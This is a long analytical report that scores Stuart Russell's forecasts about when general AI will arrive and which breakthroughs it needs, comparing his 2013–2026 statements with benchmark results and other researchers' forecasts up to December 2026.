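# Stuart Russell's predictions about general AI and the limits of deep learning, and how they have held up

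## Who is Stuart Russell, and how can his predictions be scored?

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Over 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to *Stuart Russell*, a short official biography from the Bennett School. Since 2013 he has also argued in public that machines more capable than people could escape human control. In making that argument, he has made claims about when general AI might arrive, what it still lacks, and what deep learning, the dominant method of the past decade, cannot do. Many of those claims are now old enough to check.

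### Career and standing

Russell studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and joined Berkeley in the mid-1980s. Part of his technical work deals with the gap between rationality in theory and in practice. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and in theory a rational one always picks the action with the highest expected value. But choosing takes computation, which takes time, so no such agent can exist outside trivial settings. Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

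Their remedy was "bounded optimality". For a given machine and environment, the designer looks for the program that scores best among all those the machine could run, taking thinking time into account. Classical theory looked for the best action instead. Russell and Subramanian worked this out for an automated mail-sorting facility. They proposed that AI as a whole could be the study of such programs, a claim they said "may, or may not, stand the test of time". They also judged an agent first by what it does, whether or not it thinks at all, which is a convenient standard for anyone assessing predictions about AI.

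Russell's concern about what would happen if AI succeeded grew slowly. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he had decided that the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity, and that November he presented the argument to an audience of mostly retired people at a London art gallery. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which aims to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial systems". *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) set out the argument for general readers, along with many of the predictions covered here. Russell has not softened his position since, and in June 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

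People quote Russell's predictions in large part because of his standing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the existence of his book as evidence that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. The review opened half-jokingly with Clarke's First Law, under which a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. The reviewer applied only the first half, to Russell's view that superintelligent AI is possible. The second half would count against Russell's claims about what deep learning cannot do.

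### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across essentially all cognitive tasks. Russell tends to say "human-level" or "general-purpose" AI instead. Superintelligence is AI that makes real-world decisions far better than humans can.

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, a little at a time, until the outputs fit the data, so nobody writes rules for the task itself. Russell points to Yann LeCun's team at AT&T Labs, which in the 1990s got a network to read handwritten digits without writing any code that looked for the loops of an 8. The same algorithms could also learn to recognize stop signs, dogs or police cars.

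A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it spends more computation on harder problems. Reasoning models came years after *Human Compatible*, which matters when scoring any claim Russell made in 2019 about what AI was missing.

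Much of Russell's record concerns scaling, which means improving a model by adding data, computation or size while leaving the basic method alone. In 2019 he held that scaling would not produce general AI, since faster machines "just give you the wrong answer more quickly". He thought it would take several conceptual breakthroughs, his term for new ideas rather than more computing power.

### What Russell means by general-purpose AI

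Scoring a prediction about general-purpose AI requires a definition of it, and Russell has defined it more than once. In 2019 he described a method that works across all types of problems, including large and difficult ones, while making very few assumptions. A user could ask such a system to teach a molecular biology course or govern a country without any job-specific engineering. The system would learn what it needed to know by itself, ask about anything unclear, and then make and carry out plans.

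In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) defined general-purpose AI more exactly, as systems that quickly learn to do well "in any task environment where humans (or collections of humans) can perform well".

This is a high bar. A system that needs far more practice than a person to master a job has not learned it quickly. A system also fails if there is any ordinary occupation it cannot learn. The phrase "collections of humans" means the system is compared with a hospital or an engineering firm, not just one competent adult. The essay's examples include designing and building bridges, running elections and cooking dinner for one hundred guests, so the standard also covers physical work done by robots.

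Russell used a looser definition when speaking to the World Economic Forum (2022) that June. He described a system that could do, or very quickly learn to do, any task that humans can do "with their intellects". This leaves out cooking and is close to the usual meaning of AGI. The written 2022 definition is better for scoring because it is the most precise, but readers should be told if the spoken one would change a score.

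Russell's predictions are also harder to score because he does not expect a single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". AI systems' abilities vary too much from one branch of intelligence to another. A chess program, for example, plans very well but remembers nothing, while a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan. Russell argued that by the time a system is general in every branch, it will almost certainly be far beyond humans in many of them. On this view, human-level AI and superintelligence arrive more or less together, which may be why he answered a question about when superintelligent AI will arrive by comparing his own estimate with surveys about human-level AI. Unless he separates the two, it is fair to treat his dates for them as dates for one event.

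### Dates, conditions and limits

Russell's statements come in three kinds, and different evidence counts against each.

Some of Russell's predictions give a date, however loose, for the arrival of general AI. In 2019 he thought it "quite unlikely" that success in AI would come in the next few years. A system that met his definition by about 2024 would have proved him wrong. Predictions with dates are the easiest to score once the time is up, but they are very hard to score before then. His best-known estimate, of about eighty years, has decades left to run, although an early arrival could prove it wrong at any time.

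Other predictions say that something else must happen before general AI is possible. In the 2022 essay, one such condition was a conceptual breakthrough in making decisions over long timescales. A general AI system built entirely from ideas known in 2022, with only more data and computing power, would be a clear refutation. Short of that, a system that plans well over long periods without any new idea would count against this particular condition.

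Russell's conditions are hard to score in hindsight, because after any large advance an admirer can call some ingredient the breakthrough while a critic calls it engineering. To count as a breakthrough, an advance should rest on an idea that someone can name and date, and there should be reason to think that scaling the older method would not have achieved the same result. People will still dispute some cases. Russell also wrote that once researchers had solved the problems on his 2019 list "there may be more, but not very many more", so if they solved them all and general AI still did not appear, he could say that he had allowed for it.

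The remaining statements are about what a method cannot do. Russell's most striking example is the 2015 detection of gravitational waves from two merging black holes. He wrote that producing this discovery from raw sensory data with a black-box learning system would be the triumph of "big data, big network" deep learning, "but it cannot be done". The physicists succeeded because they started from centuries of accumulated theory.

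A network that inferred the merger from raw measurements, with no physics supplied in any form, would refute Russell. An LLM that did so after reading the physics literature would not, at least not directly, because the literature would have supplied the prior knowledge he said was necessary. So scoring a claim about limits requires first specifying the method it covers. A single success with that method can refute the claim, but even years of failure only make it more plausible.

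### The scoring rules

Russell's predictions should be scored on his own wording at the time, because secondhand versions quickly become inaccurate. In 2015, at an off-the-record meeting, he suggested that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime, barring catastrophes. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* ran a story with a headline about "sociopathic" robots overrunning the human race "within a generation", which is much shorter than a child's lifetime. If Russell later changed his mind, the new statement should be scored separately, leaving the old score unchanged.

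In his 2013 talk, Russell asked the audience to imagine receiving a message from a superior alien civilization that would land in thirty to fifty years. He was contrasting how people would react to that with how calmly they take the prospect of superintelligent AI. This was an illustration and should not be scored as a prediction that such AI would arrive between 2043 and 2063.

A forecast that Russell quotes from someone else counts as his only if he adopts it. In the World Economic Forum conversation he put the experts' median at around 2045 and added that he was "a little more on the conservative side", because he thought the problem harder than people suppose. Only the second statement is his own view, and it gives no date. In both the book and the essay he quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years".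 Russell adopted that forecast in the essay when he added, "This remains true today." Counted from 2022, the range runs from 2027 to 2522.

This report judges Russell's predictions as of December 2026. The date matters because a verdict from 2020, or even 2024, can be badly out of date. It also matters for predictions of when superintelligence will arrive, since it has not arrived yet. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a Defense One article from November, that some experts thought it might arrive as soon as 2027.

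Each statement then gets one of five scores.

| Score | When a statement earns it |
|---|---|
| Right | The deadline has passed or the deciding evidence is in, and events fit the wording |
| Partly right | One part of the statement holds and another fails, or the direction was correct and the size was not |
| Wrong | Events contradict the wording as it stood on its date |
| Too early to say | Something could still prove the statement wrong, but the deadline or deciding event lies ahead |
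| Too vague to test | Nobody could name in advance a realistic event that would count against it |

The last two are easy to confuse. In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within the coming decade the field would swing back from end-to-end deep learning toward systems built on logic and probability. That prediction can be marked wrong if the swing hasn't happened by around 2032. McCarthy's range could technically be proved wrong too, but it allows for almost five centuries of delay, which makes it too wide to be informative.

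Much of what Russell says in interviews is vaguer still. He told CNN (2023) that LLMs are one piece of a jigsaw puzzle, and that researchers had not yet worked out what shape the piece was. This may be a fair description of the mood in 2023, but it is too vague to score as a prediction, because a general AI made almost entirely out of an LLM would fit the metaphor about as well as one in which the LLM played a small part.

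A score of "too early to say" can also hide the fact that a forecast is clearly going badly. If the evidence so far leans heavily one way, the score should include a note on which way.

### Why a wrong date would not refute the warnings

Russell's warnings about risk do not depend on his predictions of when general AI will arrive. Some of his colleagues thought the worry premature. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the AI100 report, a study of AI's long-term prospects, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat". Russell replied that the reasons for concern "are not predicated on imminence" (p. 150).

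Russell uses the example of astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would call it too soon to worry, and nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed" (pp. 150–151). He used the same example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book in October 2019. The year 2069 is part of the example, not a forecast about AI.

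Preparation has to begin early enough to finish before the danger arrives. A distant arrival date is therefore reassuring only if preparation won't take long, and nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligent machine.

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the comparison with an asteroid, which is a known object on a known path. He thought the warning about AI was more like being told that some "thing" will "interact" with us at some point, or being warned about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when there was little anyone could usefully do. He would rather gather general resources and wait, since people would know much more a decade before the event. He also thought it was a lot to ask the whole field to make a costly change in how it designs its systems before anyone knew what those systems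 would look like.

Hanson is right that starting early helps only if there is something useful to do. But his proposal to wait for the final decade depends on recognizing it when it comes. Russell's favorite historical example shows how hard that can be. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within a day of reading the newspaper report. If the experts in Croxton's article are anywhere near correct, the decade Hanson proposed to wait for had already begun when he posted his review.

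So if general AI arrives long before Russell's estimate, his date will be wrong but his warning will be more urgent. A later arrival would give the world more time to prepare, but it wouldn't make preparing a mistake. To refute the warning, a critic would have to show that superintelligence is impossible or that it would stay under control without special effort. A correct date wouldn't show that the warning was right, either.

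The reassuring part of his message does depend on a prediction. In 2019 he was "fairly confident that we have some breathing space". He based this on the view that superintelligence needed several major breakthroughs, not just one, so if that view was wrong, there was no breathing space.

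## When did Russell say general AI would arrive?

Russell's best-known answer, which he gave reluctantly, is "say eighty years", counted from 2019. For most of the past decade he has preferred to say "in my children's lifetime", quote other people's dates, or explain why nobody can name one. In January 2026 he gave a rough probability that suggests a much earlier arrival, but no new date.

### The children's lifetime

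Russell had already come to think general AI was closer before he said anything about it in public. He recalled in an interview with the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* (Bomke 2026, *It's time to get rid of the CEO*) that when his textbook first came out, AI that could pose any risk seemed "a very, very long way" off. During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, he concluded that the field still had no roadmap to general AI, but that he could see how one might emerge.

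Russell spoke at Dulwich in November 2013, in the middle of that sabbatical. He gave no date for AI. The aliens' "thirty to fifty years" might reflect his private estimate at the time, since the comparison works best if the two timescales are similar.

Russell's first real forecast was the remark about his children's lifetime that the *Daily Telegraph* printed in 2015. According to Dihal's (2020) review of *Human Compatible*, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, he made the remark at Davos under the Chatham House rules, which forbid naming a speaker outside the meeting.

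He gave the same answer to the writer Martin Ford in *Stuart J. Russell*, a 2018 interview. Russell said that "when pressed" he would sometimes say he expected AGI in his children's lifetime. He admitted this was a hedge, because medical advances might extend that lifetime quite a bit. He also thought AGI was probably not hundreds of years away. Around the time the book came out, he told Danny Fortson of *The Times* "in my kid's lifetime", which Fortson took to mean the next 70 or 80 years. Russell added that he was probably wrong.

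Russell's forecast of "within my children's lifetime" sets a latest date but no earliest one, so it would be correct if general AI arrived in 2030 or in 2090.

### Three forecasts in one book

*Human Compatible* first forecast that success in AI was "quite unlikely" in "the next few years" (p. 8). This was right, since no system had met Russell's definition by 2024. Some of his colleagues expected it sooner. In *Will AI rule the world?*, an interview with Harry de Quetteville about the book, Russell mentioned "serious, prominent researchers who say we only have five years". Articles about Russell can make this estimate look like his own. The UK edition reissued on 28 September 2023 (CHAI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023) has a new afterword but prints the "next few years" sentence unchanged, so the forecast period still starts in 2019.

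Russell gives the eighty-year figure later in the book (pp. 77–78). In the passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, he called this timeline "considerably more conservative than that of the typical AI researcher" and the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable". Fortson's gloss suggests that the figure came from the length of a child's lifetime, which is about eighty years. Replacing the phrase with a number meant that an early arrival could count against the prediction. General AI in 2030 would fit the Davos wording but would make "say eighty years" badly wrong.

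The eighty years are also hard to derive from Russell's other figures. He told de Quetteville that "at least half a dozen significant steps" remained. He told Ford that the missing breakthroughs were comparable in size to a dozen that the field had made in the previous sixty years, or one every five years. At that pace, six more would take thirty years and finish around 2049. Russell even expected fast progress because so much money and talent had come into the field. For general AI to take until 2099, the remaining steps would have to be much harder than the earlier ones, or more numerous than he could list. He may have believed both, but he didn't explain how he got from the steps to the date.

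In his third forecast, Russell thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that within the next few decades machines would do essentially all routine physical and mental labor more cheaply than people (pp. 119–120). Hanson thought Russell was far too credulous about this.

The three statements don't contradict each other. Routine work may not need general intelligence. Russell told Ford that employers who hire people by the hundred to repeat one task are already using humans as robots. But the long gap between the labor forecast and the one for general AI is harder to explain. If "a few decades" means about thirty years, machines would take over nearly all routine work around 2049 and then need another fifty years to learn the rest. That's possible, but an economy with so much cheap machine labor would have good reason to use it on the remaining problems. Someone who believed the labor forecast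 should probably have given a shorter timeline for general AI.

### Why he distrusts dates

Russell thinks general AI depends on new ideas. When Ford asked him for a date, he replied that the missing breakthroughs "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". Extrapolating the growth of datasets and machine speed therefore can't predict when those breakthroughs will come.

Russell's standard example is Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy on the evening of 11 September 1933. In response, Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons while on a walk the next morning. Russell told Ford that the idea came about sixteen hours after Rutherford had predicted "never". Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor the following year.

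This is a good argument against saying "never", but a weaker one against giving dates at all, because one famous surprise doesn't show how often experts are wrong or by how much. The sixteen hours also covered only the time until Szilard had the idea. He did not yet know which element would sustain the reaction, and chemists did not discover uranium fission until 1938. The bombing of Hiroshima came twelve years after his walk, so a 1933 forecast of "ten or fifteen years" would have been accurate.

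Russell described a similar lag in his own field. He told Ford that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was a "demo" of algorithms that were thirty years old. The recent successes in speech and vision likewise used networks from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and he was surprised that researchers had had the tools for so long without using them properly. If that pattern holds, a sudden breakthrough will not immediately produce general AI. But an idea that general AI needs could also already be in an old paper, not yet practical for lack of data and hardware. In that case, the arrival date would depend heavily on bigger datasets and faster machines after all.

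Russell has forecast well when the main ideas already existed. In 2018, Ford asked him when a driverless car would be able to take a passenger between two random points in Manhattan. Russell said "we'll be lucky" to have that within five years, and nobody had it by 2023. In February 2020 he told Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council that driverless cars would probably go from prototypes to real products over the next five to ten years. By January 2026 he was describing whole streets in San Francisco full of them. He also told Woodson that the 2020s would be "the decade where we figure out language", meaning that machines would be able to extract content from text and hold a conversation. ChatGPT was released less than three years later.

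### Did he shorten his estimate?

In June 2022, Russell told the World Economic Forum that he was "a little more on the conservative side" than the experts' median of around 2045. This is the first hint that his estimate had changed, since his earlier figure of eighty years, counted from 2019, gives 2099. He may have moved to an earlier date or may have been speaking loosely, and one offhand phrase is weak evidence either way.

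A year later, in July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate hearing that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, had all changed their estimates of when AI would reach human-level competence (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). They had previously thought it was decades or even centuries away. According to a Press Herald report on the hearing, a handful of prominent researchers had shortened their estimates from decades to potentially just a few years. Russell, who testified alongside Bengio, wrote only that "many researchers feel" that AGI "is on the horizon" and gave no date of his own (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

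In late 2025, a much earlier date began to appear alongside Russell's name. The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast interview from 4 December, carries the warning "2030 Might Be The Point Of No Return!" in its subtitle, and its blurb advertises an explanation of how AGI could replace humans by 2030. The forecasts in the interview are from company heads. Summify, which publishes podcast summaries, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI at before 2030, Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 2026–2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 2030–2035. According to spokengoods' summary, Russell argued that computing power was already sufficient and that the bottleneck was understanding how to build AGI correctly. He made the same argument, which gives no date, to Ford in 2018.

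Two days earlier, Russell had given a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In the exchange in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he discussed the probability of extinction and again named no year for AGI.

The clearest sign of a revision is in the January 2026 interview with Bomke. Russell said that AGI probably needed new ideas beyond today's language and reasoning models, but he declined to say what they were. His gut feeling was that there was about a 25 percent chance the breakthroughs would come before the AI investment bubble burst. If they came, he said, the result would be AGI systems more powerful than people.

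This seems to imply a shorter timeline than eighty years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median is eighty years, the cumulative chance takes about thirty-three years to reach 25 percent, and Russell can hardly have expected investors to wait until 2059. If he gave the bubble five more years, which is an assumption made here for the arithmetic, the same calculation gives a median of about twelve years, or roughly 2038.

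By January 2026, then, he had in effect shortened his estimate, probably by decades, though he hadn't said so. It is unclear when he did, because his statements between 2022 and 2025 fit either the longer or the shorter estimate. He didn't give a reason for the 25 percent. The most likely reasons are the scale of the investment, which he had told Ford would speed up breakthroughs, and the newer reasoning models, which he told Bomke were closer to AGI than language models alone. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, from October 2026, reports his later views on whether AI can share human goals, but doesn't include another date.

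The table lists his statements in order and scores each on its own wording.

| Date | Source | Wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2013 | Dulwich talk, in Russell | Aliens will land in "thirty to fifty years" | None: a thought experiment |
| 2015 | Davos remark, in Dihal | Superintelligent AI within his children's lifetime | Too early to say, leaning right |
| 2018 | Ford | AGI "in my children's lifetime"; probably not even hundreds of years | Too early to say, leaning right |
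| 2018 | Ford | "Lucky" to have fully driverless cars in five years | Right |
| 2019 | Russell, p. 8 | Success in AI "quite unlikely" in "the next few years" | Right |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible*, pp. 77–78, in Overcoming Bias | "say eighty years" | Too early to say, leaning wrong |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible*, pp. 119–120, in Overcoming Bias | Machines may do nearly all routine labor "within the next few decades" | Too early to say; mental work is ahead of physical |
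| Feb. 2020 | Woodson | The 2020s as the decade "where we figure out language" | Right |
| June 2022 | World Economic Forum | "A little more on the conservative side" than about 2045 | Too early to say, leaning wrong |
| 2022 | *If We Succeed* | Breakthroughs in "five to 500 years" | Too vague to test |
| July 2023 | Senate testimony, Russell | "Many researchers feel" AGI "is on the horizon" | None: other people's view |
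| Dec. 2025 | The Diary Of A CEO | AGI by 2030 | None: not his date |
| Jan. 2026 | *Handelsblatt* interview | About 25% that the breakthroughs come before the bubble bursts | Too early to say |

### What seven years without AGI can show

General AI did not arrive between 2019 and 2026. This is very weak evidence that Russell was right to be cautious, as an illustration with made-up assumptions shows.

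If eighty years is a median and the chance of arrival is the same every year, the chance that AGI is still absent halves every eighty years. The chance that it arrives in the seven years from the end of 2019 to the end of 2026 is then 1 − 2^(−7/80), or about 6 percent. For a more typical researcher with a median of 2050, which is thirty-one years after 2019, the chance is 1 − 2^(−7/31), or about 15 percent.

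Both forecasters thought AGI would probably not be here yet. The eighty-year forecaster gave its absence a 94 percent chance and the 2050 forecaster gave it 85 percent, so its absence favors the eighty-year forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A reader who began with no preference between them should now favor the eighty-year forecast by about 52 to 48. If AGI had arrived in 2026, the same reader should have favored the 2050 forecast at about 71 percent, which would still have left a real chance that the eighty-year forecaster had the better model and an unlikely event had occurred.

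Russell's 25 percent estimate from January 2026 has the same problem. He said the bubble would likely burst first but that AGI could come first, so neither outcome would discredit his forecast, as a single outcome could for a forecast of 1 or 99 percent. Judging such estimates properly requires either many forecasts from the same person, which Russell has not supplied, or evidence of how far the technology has come.

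### How near is AGI in December 2026?

The Remote Labor Index is one of the better measures because it tests paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

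A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is very fast, but it can't continue at that rate because the scale stops at 100. The best agent still fails more than half of the projects, and those may well be the hardest. The projects are self-contained jobs that a freelancer can do at a computer, so they leave out most of what Russell's written definition requires, such as running an election or cooking for a hundred guests. AGI has not arrived under that definition, or under his looser spoken one, which covers only work people do "with their intellects".

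Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. Mathematics is a favorable case, though, because a computer can check a proof in a way that it can't check a business or diplomatic strategy.

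Two weeks later Patel (2026) hosted the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. He predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His laundry prediction suggests that robots able to make dinner for a hundred guests are further off.

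Hassabis has revised his forecast faster than either of them. He shortened it from 3–5 years to 2–3, as the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He runs an AI company, which is a reason to discount his optimism. Erdil is a better comparison for Russell because he is the cautious one in this group, and his median is still fifty-nine years earlier than 2099.

It seems most reasonable to expect that AGI in Russell's full sense is still some years away and more likely than not to arrive before 2040. Robots are the main reason to expect it later than Patel does. The "say eighty years" prediction has not failed yet, but it can now come true only if progress stalls for a very long time. A burst bubble could cause a stall, as the collapse of the 1980s AI boom did, but that stall lasted far less than seventy years.

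## Which breakthroughs did he say were missing, and have they come?

*Human Compatible* lists four abilities that machines lacked in 2019 and would need for human-level AI: understanding language, building up knowledge, planning over long periods and managing their own thinking. As of December 2026, AI systems understand language well and have learned to manage much of their thinking. They can work on a software job for a day or more, but they still learn very little from experience after training ends.

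The table scores Russell's claim that each ability needed a new idea and would not come from a larger version of an existing method.

| Missing ability | Russell's example | Has it come? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Judging in 1973 how the Watergate affair would end | Largely | Wrong |
| Cumulative learning | Detecting a black-hole merger by building on centuries of physics | In mathematics, yes; from a model's own experience, barely | Too early to say, leaning right |
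| Discovering actions | A robot finding out for itself that standing up is useful | Partly | Partly right |
| Managing mental activity | A Go master choosing what to think about | Largely | Right |

### Language and common sense

Most human knowledge is written down, so a machine that can read doesn't have to rediscover it. Russell illustrated the difficulty of reading with a fourth-grade test question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer it, a machine must know that people wear the skates, and that the "surface" is what they skate on, not what the spectators sit on. His harder example was to read every document available at the end of 1973 and assess, with explanations, how the impeachment process against Richard Nixon would probably turn out.

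The obstacle was circular, because reading takes knowledge and knowledge comes mostly from reading. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon program, read the web from 2010 to 2018 and collected 120 million beliefs, but it had confidence in only 3 percent of them. One belief was that Nepal was a country "also known as United States". Russell thought the basic process was sound, and that hand-coded knowledge and better ways of representing facts would help start it.

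A much simpler approach worked. OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out months before the book, learned to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3 did the same in 2020 with over a hundred times as many adjustable connections and no starter set of facts. Today's models easily answer the roller-skate question and Russell's variation, in which sadistic boot-camp trainers plan the race. The Watergate test is hard to run fairly now, because every model has been trained on text that says Nixon resigned.

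Ordinary exams are no longer informative. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond from its index because the best models were scoring near the maximum. It added a test built from multi-week office projects, each with thousands of source files. This test is closer to the Watergate task.

The best evidence on Russell's side is how often models guess. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, although only Claude Fable 5.2 had better factual accuracy. Huxiu's *Gemini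 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon.

Suppose a model answers two thirds of the questions correctly, roughly what Artificial Analysis found for Claude Fable 5.1. If it guesses on 59 percent of the rest, it gives a false answer to about one question in five. If it guesses on only 4 percent of the rest, it gives a false answer to about one in 75.

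But such a wide spread among models that all read well suggests that guessing depends more on how a company trains its model than on whether the model understands the question. Carbon led the whole test in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so a model can know a great deal without guessing constantly. Models still have a milder form of NELL's problem, which was that it couldn't tell which of its beliefs were reliable. The understanding that Russell thought was missing has mostly arrived, through existing methods used at a much larger scale.

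### Cumulative learning of concepts and theories

This is the ability behind Russell's gravitational-wave example. He thought AI lacked two things that it requires.

One missing breakthrough was the ability to judge which factors are relevant to a problem. A model for predicting traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge should include the day of the week and the baseball schedule, but a model of colliding black holes should ignore both. In 2019 human engineers usually made such choices. A language model can now suggest a sensible list of factors for almost any subject, because its training text covers the subject.

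The other was the invention of concepts. Russell imagined a robot learning backgammon by watching people play. It notices that a player can move as many as four pieces only when both dice show the same number. If it can define a new concept, "doubles", its theory of the game becomes much shorter. Programs could already do this in simple cases, but in a complex theory the number of possible new concepts is enormous.

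Mathematics is the best place to look for progress, since hard proofs often need new definitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and said the model had helped solve long-standing open problems. In December 2026 GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, with the main result proved in the proof-checking language Lean. That month djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

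These results also meet a standard that Russell described to Ford. He wanted a machine to read a chemistry textbook, then solve real exam problems, not multiple-choice ones, "for the right reasons" and show its derivations. A computer-checked proof of an open problem is a stricter test, though in a different subject.

Still, Russell asked for machines that could match the cumulative learning shown by the scientific community "or by ordinary human beings in their own lifetimes". The mathematical results go a long way toward the first standard but are little evidence of learning over a lifetime. A deployed model's connections normally stay fixed, so a model that works on a company's accounts all year is no better at them by the end unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of what happened.

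Developers are working around this with written records. OpenAI says that in its coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its working memory fills up and search its earlier sessions for anything the notes left out. This resembles Russell's account of science. He pointed out that later scientists had only the books and papers of earlier ones, never their experiences. But a person who relied on notes for everything learned since graduation would be at a serious disadvantage, because much of skill is hard to write down. Of the items on Russell's list, continual learning is the most clearly still missing, and nobody has yet shown whether it needs a new idea.

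### Actions at many levels

Russell called the discovery of abstract actions "the most important step needed to reach human-level AI". His clearest explanation is in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor-control decisions, and a PhD, according to the book, takes a trillion.

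People plan with large units such as "apply for a visa" rather than a trillion individual steps, and break each unit into smaller ones only when its time comes. Russell told McKinsey in *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI* that he did not invent the Metro or the PhD. Civilization had already put both in a library of actions, and he could combine them. Algorithms could make long plans once someone supplied the library, but they couldn't build it themselves.

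Language models mostly avoided that problem. Russell wrote that people pass the library down through language, so a model trained on text learns much of it. The training text includes thousands of accounts of how to fix a bug or organize a conference, with the steps in order. Russell lists language and long-range planning as separate breakthroughs, but progress in language has also brought some progress in planning.

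*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, gives one estimate of how long a plan such a model can carry out. They timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. In March 2025 the best model's figure was around 50 minutes, and the top figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been somewhat faster than the trend.

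A 50 percent success rate is too low for most jobs, though, and METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, more realistically tests whether the people who maintain a software project would accept the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison that November. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

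Robots are further behind. Russell's test was whether a robot that starts out able only to send currents to its motors could discover standing up. It would have to find out for itself that being upright helps with walking, shaking hands and seeing over walls. Researchers could already train a robot with a reward for keeping its head high, but he did not count that because the trainer supplies the concept of standing.

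Language models can now direct robots through most of the basic tasks in a trial benchmark from Artificial Analysis, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. This shows that the models can use the existing human library of actions in the physical world, but not that they can add to it. Russell also wanted machines to find useful actions that have no name in any language. Driverless cars do drive people to work, but engineers designed their levels of planning.

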